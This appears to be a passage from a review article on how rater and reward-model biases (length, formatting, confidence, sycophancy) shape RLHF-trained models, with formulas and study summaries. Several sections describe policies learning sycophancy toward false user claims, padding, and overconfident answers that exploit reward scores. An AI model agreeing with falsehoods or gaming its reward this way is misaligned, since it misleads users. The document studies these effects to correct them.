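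Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) provide better evidence in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, which analyses 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people in PRISM. Length counted for less in the ratings of people who had said in written feedback that they wanted shorter answers, even when they had said so in an earlier conversation. It counted for more among people who wanted longer answers. These people seem to have known what they wanted and rated answers accordingly. The weight a person gave to length was also fairly stable, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such ratings are arbitrary.

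Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, treats style as part of a chatbot's value to its users. From Arena votes, he estimates that tastes differ mainly over features such as readability, length, tone and formatting. Tastes also vary sensibly with the task. Users value complex language in mathematics and coding but mostly not in practical advice, and they value formatting most when they want information or guidance. He estimates that the improvement in chatbots between July 2024 and July 2025 was worth $37 to $53 a month to the average user. For practical guidance, over 40% of the gain came from style rather than more capable models.

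One view is that researchers who call a preference for warmth, formatting or detail a bias are imposing their own taste. On this view, a rater who likes a cheerful, well-organised answer isn't making a mistake, and would still like it however long they thought about it. This is convincing for warmth, for numbered steps in a recipe, and for much of the preference for detail.

Explaining a rater's choice as a preference is less convincing when a feature changes how accurate the rater believes an answer is. Hosking's crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors in assertive answers, although those answers contained at least as many, and overlooking an error is a mistake rather than a preference. In PRISM, participants rated the importance of factual answers at 89 out of 100 on average, nearly the highest of the seven qualities that Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared. People who want the facts but choose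 a false answer because it sounds confident don't get what they wanted.

Personal taste also explains few individual votes. In the PRISM analysis, information about the individual improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what raters prefer in general improved them by 1.11. The median person had only six conversations, too few to estimate individual tastes well, so the analysis may understate their effect. But most of the leaning that could be predicted was shared by many raters, who could have the same taste or be making the same mistake.

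Caoui's estimates can't separate bias from preference because he treats each vote as a measure of what the answer was worth to the voter. He finds that users strongly dislike tentative answers, so by his measure, a model that stopped hedging when it was unsure would leave its users better off, even if they believed more of its mistakes.

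## What reward models copy from raters and what they add

Raters' biases reach the policy only through the reward model's scores. If the reward model exaggerates a bias, or has one that no rater shares, the policy learns that too.

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared people with reward models by giving both the same counterfactual pairs. They tested five features: length, list-like structure, technical jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, which they define as many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. For each feature, GPT-4o wrote 100 pairs in which one version had more of it. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The questions for vagueness required knowledge of language-processing research, so the researchers judged those pairs themselves. All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data.

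People slightly disfavoured the exaggerated features, while the reward models favoured them. The average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. Averaged over the five features, the models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs.

That percentage makes the models look like worse copies than they are, because the raters' majority choice was often unreliable. The paper's agreement figures imply that all three raters chose the same answer in only about 16% of the length pairs, while three people picking at random between two answers would all agree 25% of the time. Even a model that copied the raters' taste perfectly would contradict many of these majority choices. Comparing how often raters and models chose the exaggerated version overall is more reliable, since errors on single pairs partly cancel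 out.

People chose the padded version in 33.7% of pairs and the reward models chose it in 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. The models' choices on jargon were close to an even split, so they hadn't learned people's dislike of it. The models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often.

People had no clear preference about sycophancy, and the reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did. Although their overall rates were similar, people and reward models disagreed on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs. Language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version more often, roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Developers who replace raters with such judges may therefore add sycophancy that the raters would not have rewarded.

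### How a mild leaning becomes a firm rule

In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, structured answers beat unstructured ones 65.5% of the time, and answers with jargon beat answers without it 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat the preference labels as human, although Skywork mixes several datasets and not all of its labels came from people.

If nothing else in a pair helped to predict the winner, a 65.5% win rate would give structured answers a lead of 0.64 points, the natural logarithm of 65.5/34.5. A test based only on which answer scores higher would count that lead as a win every time, as it would a lead of 0.01. In ordinary pairs, differences in content often outweigh a small lead. Counterfactual pairs have few such differences, so a reward model that had copied the raters exactly could favour structure in every pair. A majority of three raters who each favoured structure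 65.5% of the time would favour it in only 73% of pairs, because people's votes vary.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example of a reward model narrowly preferring a false answer to a correct one. The question was why leaves change colour. The correct answer explained the loss of chlorophyll in two sentences, while the false one was long, used bold text and invented an "autumn hormone". The model scored the false answer −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a 50.4% preference for the false answer, which is nearly a tie, but choosing the higher-scoring answer would still select the false one.

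So some of the apparent exaggeration comes from ignoring the size of a lead. That can't explain why reward models tended to prefer padded answers when people tended to prefer the shorter ones. Longer answers usually contain more information, so a reward model may learn to credit length itself and then overrate answers that are merely padded. But Skywork's labels provide little evidence for this, because they had about the same link with length as the new human judgments, which went against the longer version.

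Zhang and colleagues showed that a small amount of data can bias a reward model toward formatted answers. They started with a dataset labelled by GPT-4 and removed every pair containing the formatting under study. Then they added a few pairs in which a formatted answer beat the same answer without the formatting. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 pairs that differed only in format.

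| Planted pairs added | Preference for lists | Preference for bold text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the removals, so 0.14% was at most 100 pairs. Those pairs were enough to raise the preference for lists by 20 points.

The planted pairs were unusually effective because their two answers differed only in format, so the reward model could reduce its loss on them only by scoring the format higher. The rest of the data contained no formatted answers, so nothing in it counteracted this. Ordinary votes are less consistent, so the same number of them would probably have a smaller effect. The experiment shows how sensitive reward models are to a consistent signal, but it involved no human raters and so doesn't measure how strong their biases are.

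In the first row, the reward model favoured bold text 57.5% of the time, slightly more than chance would easily explain, even though its training data contained no bold text. It can't have learned this preference directly from the labels.

### What the pretrained model adds

A reward model usually starts as a language model, so it has learned from a vast amount of text before it is trained on ratings. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined how much of that earlier learning survives. They had ten leading reward models score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of the ten on the same preference data, building one on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the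 Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships lower. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the Llama and Gemma language models that the reward models were built from.

They then trained their own reward models from both starting points, with identical data and settings. On Skywork's roughly 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed until about a third of the way through training but never closed. With another dataset, about 100,000 pairs removed most of the difference between Llama and Gemma. Models built on Qwen, a Chinese family, still differed from both after that many. Another team's pair of reward models had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training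 method was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

Because the preference data was the same, raters can't have caused these differences. The leanings may still come from people, since people wrote much of the text that language models learn from, but those writers weren't judging a chatbot's answers. The experiments also concern values in one-word answers, and nobody has shown that a preference for padding or bold text survives from pretraining in the same way, although the results for both would fit that explanation.

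### How training multiplies a small lead

The question about Rome showed how a policy can turn a small lead in score into a near-certainty. The rule behind it, that the best policy multiplies its starting odds by e raised to the difference in reward divided by β, follows from the training objective. Take one prompt and two possible answers, A and B. Suppose training moves a tiny amount of probability, ε, from B to A. The average reward rises by ε · (r(A) − r(B)), and the KL penalty rises by

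ε · β · ( log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B)) )

At the best policy no such move helps, so the two amounts are equal. Dividing both by εβ and removing the logarithms gives

π(A) / π(B) = ( π₀(A) / π₀(B) ) × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

A lead of 0.24, about the size of Arena's coefficient for length, means raters prefer the longer answer 56% of the time. If the starting model was equally likely to write either answer and β is 0.1, the odds become e^2.4, or 11 to 1, and the policy writes the longer answer 92% of the time.

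The table applies the formula to three leads, assuming the odds start even. The leads for headers and length come from Arena and are for an answer one standard deviation ahead of its rival. The lead for structure comes from the 65.5% in Skywork.

| Feature | Lead in score | Raters' preference | Policy, β = 0.5 | Policy, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headers | 0.029 | 50.7% | 51.4% | 57.2% |
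| Length | 0.24 | 56.0% | 61.8% | 91.7% |
| Structure | 0.64 | 65.5% | 78.2% | 99.8% |

A value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies.

The formula multiplies a deserved lead just as much as one that comes from bias. If a short answer gains 1 point for being right and a wrong one gains 0.24 for being longer, the right answer leads by 0.76, and with β at 0.1 its odds against the wrong one rise about 2,000-fold. Bias decides the outcome when the two answers score about the same on everything else. This can happen with length on almost every prompt, because a policy can nearly always write a longer version of the same answer. That helps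 to explain why answers more than doubled in length in the experiment by Singhal and colleagues, although raters had chosen the longer answer less than 56% of the time.

Repeated training compounds the effect. Zhang and colleagues used their biased reward models to train policies, with a KL coefficient of 0.1 for DPO. Policies trained over several rounds, writing new answers each time, used much more bold text and many more lists than policies trained once. In each round, the researchers measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. Under the formula, two such rounds with a lead of 0.24 and β at 0.1 would multiply the odds of the longer answer by 11 twice, raising its probability from 50% to 99%.

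### When training increases sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the same mathematics to prompts in which a user states something false. Let p be the probability that the starting model agrees with the user. Let M₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over its agreeing answers, and M₀ the average over answers that correct the user. (The paper's own β is the inverse of the one used here.) Training then changes the share of agreeing answers by

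p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / (pM₁ + (1 − p)M₀)

Agreement increases whenever M₁ is larger than M₀. With p at 50%, β at 0.1 and every agreeing answer 0.24 points ahead, the formula gives an increase of 42 percentage points, to the same 92% as before. Because the formula includes the factor p(1 − p), the increase is smaller when the starting model rarely agrees. If it agreed only 1% of the time, the same lead would raise that to 10%.

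When the KL penalty is strong, comparing the average rewards of the two kinds of answer is enough to predict which will become more common. When it is weak, a few very high scores can matter more. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is especially charming, scores 3. Corrections score higher on average, so a developer who checked only the averages would expect training to reduce agreement. Starting from an even split, training with a strong penalty (β = 5) does lower agreement to 47%, but training with a weak one (β = 0.5) raises it to 85%, nearly all of it in the charming style.

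Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions that included a false suggestion or challenge from the user. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had a policy write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the rest. The same reward model can therefore make a policy more sycophantic on some questions and more truthful on others.

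The paper traces the difference in reward to raters who favour agreement. Its proof assumes a reward model with unlimited data and capacity, which would reproduce the raters' preferences exactly if the Bradley-Terry formula described them. Real reward models also carry biases from pretraining, so we can't attribute all of the 30% to 40% to raters. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but haven't tested, that sycophancy will be worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they will favour answers that share their misconceptions.

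The paper proposes subtracting β · log(M₁ / M₀) from the score of any answer that agrees with a false claim, whenever that quantity is positive. In the example, the penalty is 0.24, which exactly cancels the lead. This penalty gives the policy closest to what ordinary training would have produced, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model. But it requires a reliable way to detect both that an answer agrees with the user and that the user is wrong, and the paper doesn't test it in training.

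### Correcting the scores

Zhang and colleagues tried two ways to remove a reward model's bias toward bold text and lists. The simpler one, deleting every pair that contained either, removed 57% of their data and lowered the model's accuracy on difficult chat comparisons from 71.4% to 64.4%. They did better by training a reward model to produce two scores, one that tracked formatting and one that didn't, and using only the second. The preference for bold fell from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy.

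Another approach is to add training examples in which the biased answer loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues took answers that raters had rejected, rewrote them to be longer, vaguer or more technical, and trained the reward models to keep rejecting them. The models' disagreement with people fell by 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure. That rise is within the margin of error, but it is expected, because people liked structure as much as the models did, so there was little to correct.

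Length raises the same problem. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone, then trained the reward model to stop following that prediction. On comparisons Anthropic collected, the correction made the reward model more accurate when raters had chosen the shorter answer and less accurate when they had chosen the longer one. Raters had chosen the longer answer in 58% of pairs, so overall accuracy fell slightly. Zhao and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy came from a shortcut. Some of it may have, but longer answers are also often more complete, and raters may have chosen them for that reason.

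The curve their network learned is some evidence that reward models copy this bias from people. The network's scores rose steeply with length among short answers, then levelled off. Similarly, in the French arena's votes, extra words helped short answers more than long ones.

Removing a misleading cue doesn't give a reward model a better basis for scoring answers. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) adjusted only the last step, in which a reward model turns its internal activity into a score. Their method estimates which features most affect the scores on a new set of answers and reduces their influence. No single correction worked best for every dataset and reward model. On Arena votes where style conflicted with the voters' choice, average accuracy across five reward models rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, about the same as random guessing.

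### When one bias replaces another

Corrections can also interfere with each other. Shinoda and colleagues suppressed five biases at once by holding constant the activity of less than 2% of a reward model's neurons. Accuracy improved or held steady on most of their tests, but it fell on pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs. Correcting a preference for paragraphs should have helped on those pairs, and the researchers suspect that the corrections interacted.

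Lamparth and colleagues found a more serious case when they trained a small Llama model with a penalty for every token it wrote. As they raised the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, and its sycophancy didn't change significantly. The same training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty was responsible for both shifts.

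They call this reward bias substitution. A policy under pressure to be brief can raise its reward by dropping hedges, because hedges take up tokens and reward models tend to score hedged answers lower anyway. However, the rise in confidence was small, and the model became overconfident mainly because it was wrong more often. Shorter answers may have left it less room to recall a fact before committing to an answer.

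A developer who tests only the corrected reward model can't detect such a substitution. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four cases that share the same reward model, correction and test answers but start training from different policies. Any score computed from the test answers is the same in all four cases, even if the tester knows each answer's true quality. Yet after training, the correction succeeds in the first case, succeeds but strengthens a second bias in the second, swaps one bias for another without improving the answers in the third, and makes the answers worse by overcorrecting in the fourth. The starting policy matters because it determines what training can change. For example, training can't reduce hedging in a policy that never hedges.

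Published corrections have the same weakness. One method, post-hoc reward calibration, estimates the effect of length from a set of scored answers and subtracts it. When Lamparth and colleagues tested it on five reward models, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when all answers were pooled. But a policy has to choose among answers to the same prompt, and on one benchmark the four best reward models now favoured the shorter of those answers. For three of them, the new bias was stronger than the original one.

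The remedy is to train a policy on the corrected scores, or at least use them to select answers, and then measure the answers' accuracy and biases that the correction didn't target. None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough of these tests to show that a bias was gone. Liu and colleagues ran some of them. A Llama policy trained with their corrected reward model wrote 291 words on average instead of 318 and was less sycophantic, and a language model judged its answers equally good. They didn't report how confident its answers had become.

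A correction can therefore give a policy traits that look like its raters' preferences. Someone who saw only the terse, overconfident Llama model might suppose that its raters disliked detail and rewarded certainty, when a developer's penalty had produced both traits. Of the biases in reward models, the preference for lists is the most likely to be human, because people shown the same pairs shared it. The preference for padding is much less likely to be human, and the choice between "Love" and "Freedom" depended on which company's language model the reward model was built on. Since a reward model's biases are only partly human, a bias found there is good evidence about raters only if people show it too.

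## What the biases show about attention, time and expertise

In arenas and experiments, people favour longer answers and overlook errors in assertive ones, so reward models can't be the only source of these biases. Why people judge this way is less clear. Someone who chose the long, wrong answer about New York may have been in a hurry, too tired to concentrate or not knowledgeable enough to judge the answers. A simple model of a rater shows why we can't tell from votes alone which explanation is right.

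### A cheap cue and a costly check

Suppose a rater wants to know how much better the longer of two answers is. Call the true difference in quality q, which is negative if the longer answer is worse. Before looking, the rater assumes that q averages zero across pairs, with a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. The difference in length gives a quick estimate, equal to q plus a random error with a variance of 4. Reading the answers and checking their claims gives a slower estimate, equal to q plus a random error with variance v.

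The most accurate way to combine the two is to weight each by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error:

estimate of q = (length cue / 4 + check / v) / (1 + 1/4 + 1/v)

The 1 in the second bracket is the precision of the rater's starting assumption. If the check is careful, v might be 0.25, which gives length a weight of 0.25/5.25, or about 0.05, and the check a weight of 4/5.25, or about 0.76. If the check is poor, v might be 4. The weight on length then rises to 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17, and the weight on the check falls to the same figure. The rater trusts length equally in both cases, and length gains weight only because the check is less precise.

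Suppose that length alone suggests the longer answer is 2 points better. The rater votes for it if the final estimate of its advantage is above zero, which depends partly on the random error in the check. The table shows the longer answer's share of the votes when the two answers are equally good and when the longer one is 1 point worse. The third rater checks as carefully as the first but overrates length, treating the error in length as having a variance of 1 instead of 4.

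| Rater | Weight on length | Weight on check | Votes for longer answer, equally good | Votes for longer answer, 1 point worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful check | 0.05 | 0.76 | 60% | 4% |
| Poor check | 0.17 | 0.17 | 84% | 69% |
| Careful check, overrates length | 0.17 | 0.67 | 84% | 16% |

Even a careful rater favors the longer of two equally good answers. Raters can't check quality perfectly, so it is sensible for them to use length as an imperfect cue. This is still a bias, because a rater who could check perfectly would not have it.

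Hurry, fatigue and ignorance can all raise v. A rater with 90 seconds skims the second half of an answer. A tired rater reads all of it but takes in half. A rater who knows no astrophysics reads every word carefully but can't tell whether the claims are true. If v is 4 for all three, they vote the same way, and researchers can't tell them apart by collecting more votes. The rater who overrates length also votes like them when the answers are equally good, but rejects most of the long answers that are worse. Researchers can therefore identify that mistake by including pairs in which they know the longer answer is worse.

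Recording how long raters take also doesn't show whether they were in a hurry or lacked expertise, since either can lead to a short rating time. In this model, a rater who goes by length alone picks the better answer 65% of the time. A few minutes of checking raises that to 86% for an expert but only 70% for a novice, so the novice has less reason to spend the time.

Changing the conditions is more informative, because each explanation predicts a different response.

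| Change | Inattentive rater | Hurried rater | Rater without the knowledge | Rater who overrates the cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More time | Little change | Less bias | Little change | Little change |
| Experts as raters | Little change | Little change | Less bias | Little change |
| Easier facts to check | Little change | Less bias | Less bias | Little change |
| Pay for accuracy | Less bias | Little change | Little change | Little change |
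| Learning which answers were right | Little change | Little change | Little change | Less bias |

These are only tendencies, because experts also check faster and a novice with a search engine can use extra time to learn. Fatigue should make a bias grow during a shift. The last row has some support for confidence, because in the experiment by Sah, Moore and MacCoun, an adviser's confidence did not affect how far people followed the advice when feedback was free.

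### Attention without verification

Hosking and colleagues tested whether crowdworkers were paying attention by sometimes replacing one answer in a pair with the same model's answer to a different request. The crowdworkers rated the mismatched answer lower more than 97% of the time.

Raters seem to have paid much less attention to the truth. One group marked ten types of error in 900 answers, and another scored the same answers for overall quality. The researchers estimated how much each type of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of what the request had said lowered it much less. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, crowdworkers' agreement was 0.94 about refusals and 0.64 about factual errors, which take more work to find.

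Together these results suggest that raters pay attention to answers but don't verify them. However, the small weight on factual errors partly reflects the method. The analysis relied on errors that crowdworkers had marked, and the researchers' later checks found far more. If many false answers are unmarked, the answers with and without marks look more alike than they should, and the analysis underestimates the penalty for falsehood. Raters would then seem to care less about truth than they do, but it would also mean that people looking for errors had missed many of them.

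Crowdworkers also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in the mismatched answers, although pairing an answer with the wrong question doesn't make it false or inconsistent. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a first impression and let it influence their judgment of the details. They suggest that trained raters with an incentive to be accurate would do better, but they didn't test this.

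In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how people read 1,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They blurred the text so that the 300 participants had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Participants disproportionately skipped the later parts of answers. They reread something in 54% of trials, most often the answer they were about to choose. Of those who went back at all, 74% looked at their chosen answer last, as if to confirm a decision. Participants returned to the prompt in only about a quarter of trials.

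Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, found a similar pattern with webcams, which are less precise but don't require blurred text. Their 59 crowdworkers looked most at the early part of an answer, and some barely read the answers, even though the researchers had excluded 24 other workers for poor work. A model given only the question and answers correctly predicted which answer a worker would prefer about 55% of the time, little better than guessing. Adding the mouse and gaze records raised that to 64%. People may read an answer for longer because they already like it, so this doesn't show that reading more of an answer made them choose it. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, also recorded different reading patterns for preferred and rejected answers in a laboratory eye-tracking study of 24 people.

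If raters skip the end of a long answer, the unread paragraphs can still win it votes. None of these studies tested this, but researchers could put the same false claim in either the first or the last paragraph and count how often raters catch it.

### What a few careless votes can do

Inattention can also affect results without favouring any kind of answer. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing two of more than 57,000 Chatbot Arena votes changed which model ranked first. In both votes, GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to a much weaker model. Without those losses, it overtook another version of GPT-4.

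The Bradley-Terry formula gives such votes unusually large influence. Each vote moves a model's score by the difference between the result and the probability that the formula gave it. If a strong model has a 95% chance of beating a weak one, a win raises the strong model's score by 0.05 and a loss lowers it by 0.95, so one loss offsets 19 wins.

Tamara Broderick, the research's senior author, says in the MIT News article *Study* that voters in such cases may have misclicked, not paid attention or not known which answer was better. The finding strongly suggests that a narrow lead is fragile, but it is poor evidence of how often voters are careless. On a platform with expert annotators and better prompts, researchers had to remove 83 of 2,575 votes to change the top model. The experts may have been more careful, or the best model may have had a bigger lead.

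*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a rough idea of how noisy individual choices are. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If we ignore ties, we would expect this rate if raters went against their usual leaning in one choice out of five, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The researchers found that slight preferences were especially unstable and used only strong ones to test their models.

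Developers might respond by keeping the most consistent raters, but this could make a bias worse. In the cue-and-check model, a careful rater who sees the same two equally good answers twice makes the same choice only 52% of the time, while one who checks poorly does so 73% of the time. This is because checking errors vary between viewings, while the difference in length stays the same. Selecting for consistency on close pairs would therefore favour the raters who rely most on length.

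### What rating times can show

If hurry causes a bias, slower ratings should depend less on cues such as length, confidence and formatting. Records of rating time don't show this pattern, partly because people are slow for different reasons.

Raters who work fast can still be careful. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, one annotator rated pairs of stories so quickly that the researchers considered excluding the data. They kept it because the annotator was an English major and professional reader who worked at a steady pace. Removing this person's ratings also changed the results about as much as removing those of much slower annotators.

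Raters who take longer aren't always being more careful. de Langis and colleagues found that longer reading times went with lower agreement between annotators. If people had spent the extra time working out which answer was right, they should have agreed more. Hard pairs probably take longer and cause more disagreement. A developer who weighted votes by the time spent on them would therefore give more influence to votes on which raters tended to agree less. Going back to an answer, however, went with higher agreement.

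Comparisons between crowdworkers and researchers have a related weakness. Hosking and colleagues found more errors than their crowdworkers did, but the researchers probably had more time, more practice and a stronger reason to care, any of which could explain the difference.

Researchers could isolate the effect of time by randomly assigning raters different time limits for the same pairs of answers. Giving everyone the same limit of 3 or 10 minutes can't show what more time would change. In some pairs, the longer or more confident answer should be wrong. Giving half of the raters in each group a search engine would also show whether extra time helps only when people can look things up.

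### Experts who favour length

*JudgmentBench* tests unusually directly whether expertise removes the preference for length, by reversing which of two legal documents was longer. Its 51 lawyers had 3 to 35 years of experience. Eleven worked for large law firms, and 40 came through Snorkel AI, a data company. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents, which included memos, checklists and contract analyses, at three levels of quality.

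The lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison. The instructions encouraged them to spend no more than 20 minutes on an evaluation, so few can have been short of time. They may have been trying to get through 30 tasks, or may have found that a quick look was enough.

The better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original pairs, so a lawyer who always picked the longer document would have scored almost perfectly. For the new pairs, the researchers aimed to make the worse document longer than the better one by the same number of words. For example, if the better document had 1,400 words and the worse one 1,000, the new version of the worse one should have about 1,800. Twelve of the lawyers judged these pairs.

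The excellent document had won 70.3% of the original comparisons and won 43.7% of the new ones. The researchers assume that quality adds Q percentage points to its chance of winning, while length adds L points when the excellent document is longer and subtracts L when it is shorter:

50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving these gives 13.3 points for length and 7.0 for everything else, so length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3 points above chance. With so few lawyers, the margin of error on that share runs from about 44% to 94%.

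The lawyers also seem to have responded more to which document was longer than to how much longer it was, as one would expect if they used length as a quick cue. In the original pairs, they preferred the better document 64% of the time when the difference in length was smallest and 66% when it was largest, with no clear trend.

Lawyers with three years of experience or less chose the better document 75% of the time, and those with at least 20 years did so 56% of the time. Because the better document was nearly always longer, this gap could mean that the senior lawyers were worse at recognising the intended quality or that they were less impressed by length. There were also only three lawyers in the first group and seven in the second. Slower evaluations favoured the better document 71% of the time and faster ones 65%, which again could mean that the slower lawyers judged quality more accurately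 or that they gave more credit for length.

*Style Over Substance* (2023), an early study, compared experts with crowdworkers. Crowdworkers gave similar ratings to different sets of answers that contained factual errors, which suggests that they did little checking. The experts checked facts, though imperfectly, and were more willing to declare a tie. A rater who checks two answers and finds them equally good will naturally call a tie, whereas one who relies only on a cue such as length will usually find a reason to choose. But the experts judged only 200 pairs, and they were biased toward the second answer on the screen, while crowdworkers favoured the first.

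Expertise therefore seems to help people find factual errors but not to stop them from relying on cues. General education may do even less, since Scale AI's highly educated users also favoured longer answers. In the cue-and-check model, an expert's knowledge lowers v only if the expert uses it, and two minutes may be too little time to apply it to a pair of legal memos.

### What raters expect

Some cues come from outside the answer. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six models after reading a page that described it accurately, oversold it or undersold it. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5. Participants then tried to recreate an image, wrote a message about a job and invented funny acronyms.

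Before starting the tasks, people rated the intelligence of an oversold model at 5.46 out of 7 on average and an undersold one at 4.79. After three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people had actually used, and how the model was described made no significant difference.

The cue-and-check model explains how this could happen to a reasonable person. Suppose the rater starts by expecting one model to be 1 point better, instead of no difference. That expectation has a weight of 1/5.25, or 0.19, if the check is careful, and 1/1.5, or 0.67, if the check is poor. Reputation should therefore matter most when quality is hard to judge. In line with this, the descriptions most clearly affected how people worked when they were inventing acronyms, a task with no correct answer. But everyone did that task last, so the effects may also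 have built up over the session.

Morabito and colleagues also found that changes in people's opinions of a model were related to whether it had met their expectations and how confident they felt using it, but not to the quality of their work. The finding about work quality is less certain. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.30 with those of human judges, about the same as the judges had with one another. Scores this noisy could hide a real link between the quality of people's work and their opinions of the model.

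The researchers suggest that the votes behind public leaderboards measure voters' expectations at least as much as the models themselves. This is doubtful for Arena, where voters see two unnamed models and expectations could affect their votes only if they recognised a model by its style. Expectations are a more serious problem for thumbs-up ratings inside a product, because users know which company's model they are using.

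### Discounting unreliable ratings

Instead of working out why a rating is unreliable, developers could simply give it less weight. Many versions of the Bradley-Terry formula include a number, β, that researchers call the rater's rationality (it has nothing to do with the β that sets the strength of the KL penalty):

P(a rater prefers answer A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(a − b)))

When β is large, the rater nearly always picks the answer with the higher score. When β is zero, the rater might as well flip a coin. Developers usually use one value for every rating. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each rating its own:

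β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold θ sets how high D must be before the choice loses much of its influence, and k sets how sharply that influence falls. When two answers have nearly equal scores, each rating affects their scores in proportion to its β, so a single sound rating with a β of 0.9 can outweigh three suspect ones with a β of 0.1 each.

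The researchers tested this on questions that tend to provoke errors such as the sunk cost fallacy. They simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four. Before training, a language model answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly. After training on these ratings, it answered under 2% correctly with a fixed β and 67.6% with a separate β for each rating.

These gains depended on how well the language model detected bias. Compared with fixed-β training, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the model detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four that it detected less than 55% of the time. So the method works when a model can already recognise the mistake. A vote for a longer answer is much harder to classify as a mistake, because the rater may have wanted the extra text.

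The study involved no human raters, and its β doesn't measure how people judge. The detector was given the question and the answers, but no information about how long a person spent or what they knew. The formula also describes a different kind of failure from that of the rater with a poor check in the earlier example. As β falls, votes approach an even split, but that rater chose a worse, longer answer 69% of the time. A low β can reduce the harm from that vote but doesn't explain why the rater chose the worse answer.

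### Whether strain changes what raters reward

Fatigue could make raters check less. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that prolonged strain might also change what raters like. They suggest that raters who spend their days with distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation and are slow to give advice.

If a fraction f of ratings come from people under strain, and strain raises the chance of preferring a validating answer by δ, the overall preference for that answer rises by f × δ. For example, if 20% of ratings come from people under strain and the effect is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gives the validating answer a reward 0.12 higher than the alternative. Training on that reward with a KL penalty of 0.1 would move a policy from giving the validating answer half the time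 to giving it 77% of the time.

All these inputs are illustrative, and the evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderators, not from people who compare chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that a rater should prefer validating answers more strongly as their exposure to distressing content accumulates, which only companies that keep records of individual raters can check. The other four concern the behaviour of trained models, which could differ for many other reasons, including a company's decision to make its chatbot warmer.

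Researchers could also use such records to distinguish the effects of strain from those of ordinary tiredness. If tired raters check less, every cue should influence their ratings more as a work shift goes on, including length and confidence on neutral questions. If strain changes what raters value, the change should appear mainly in how they rate validating answers to people in distress.

### Which inferences hold

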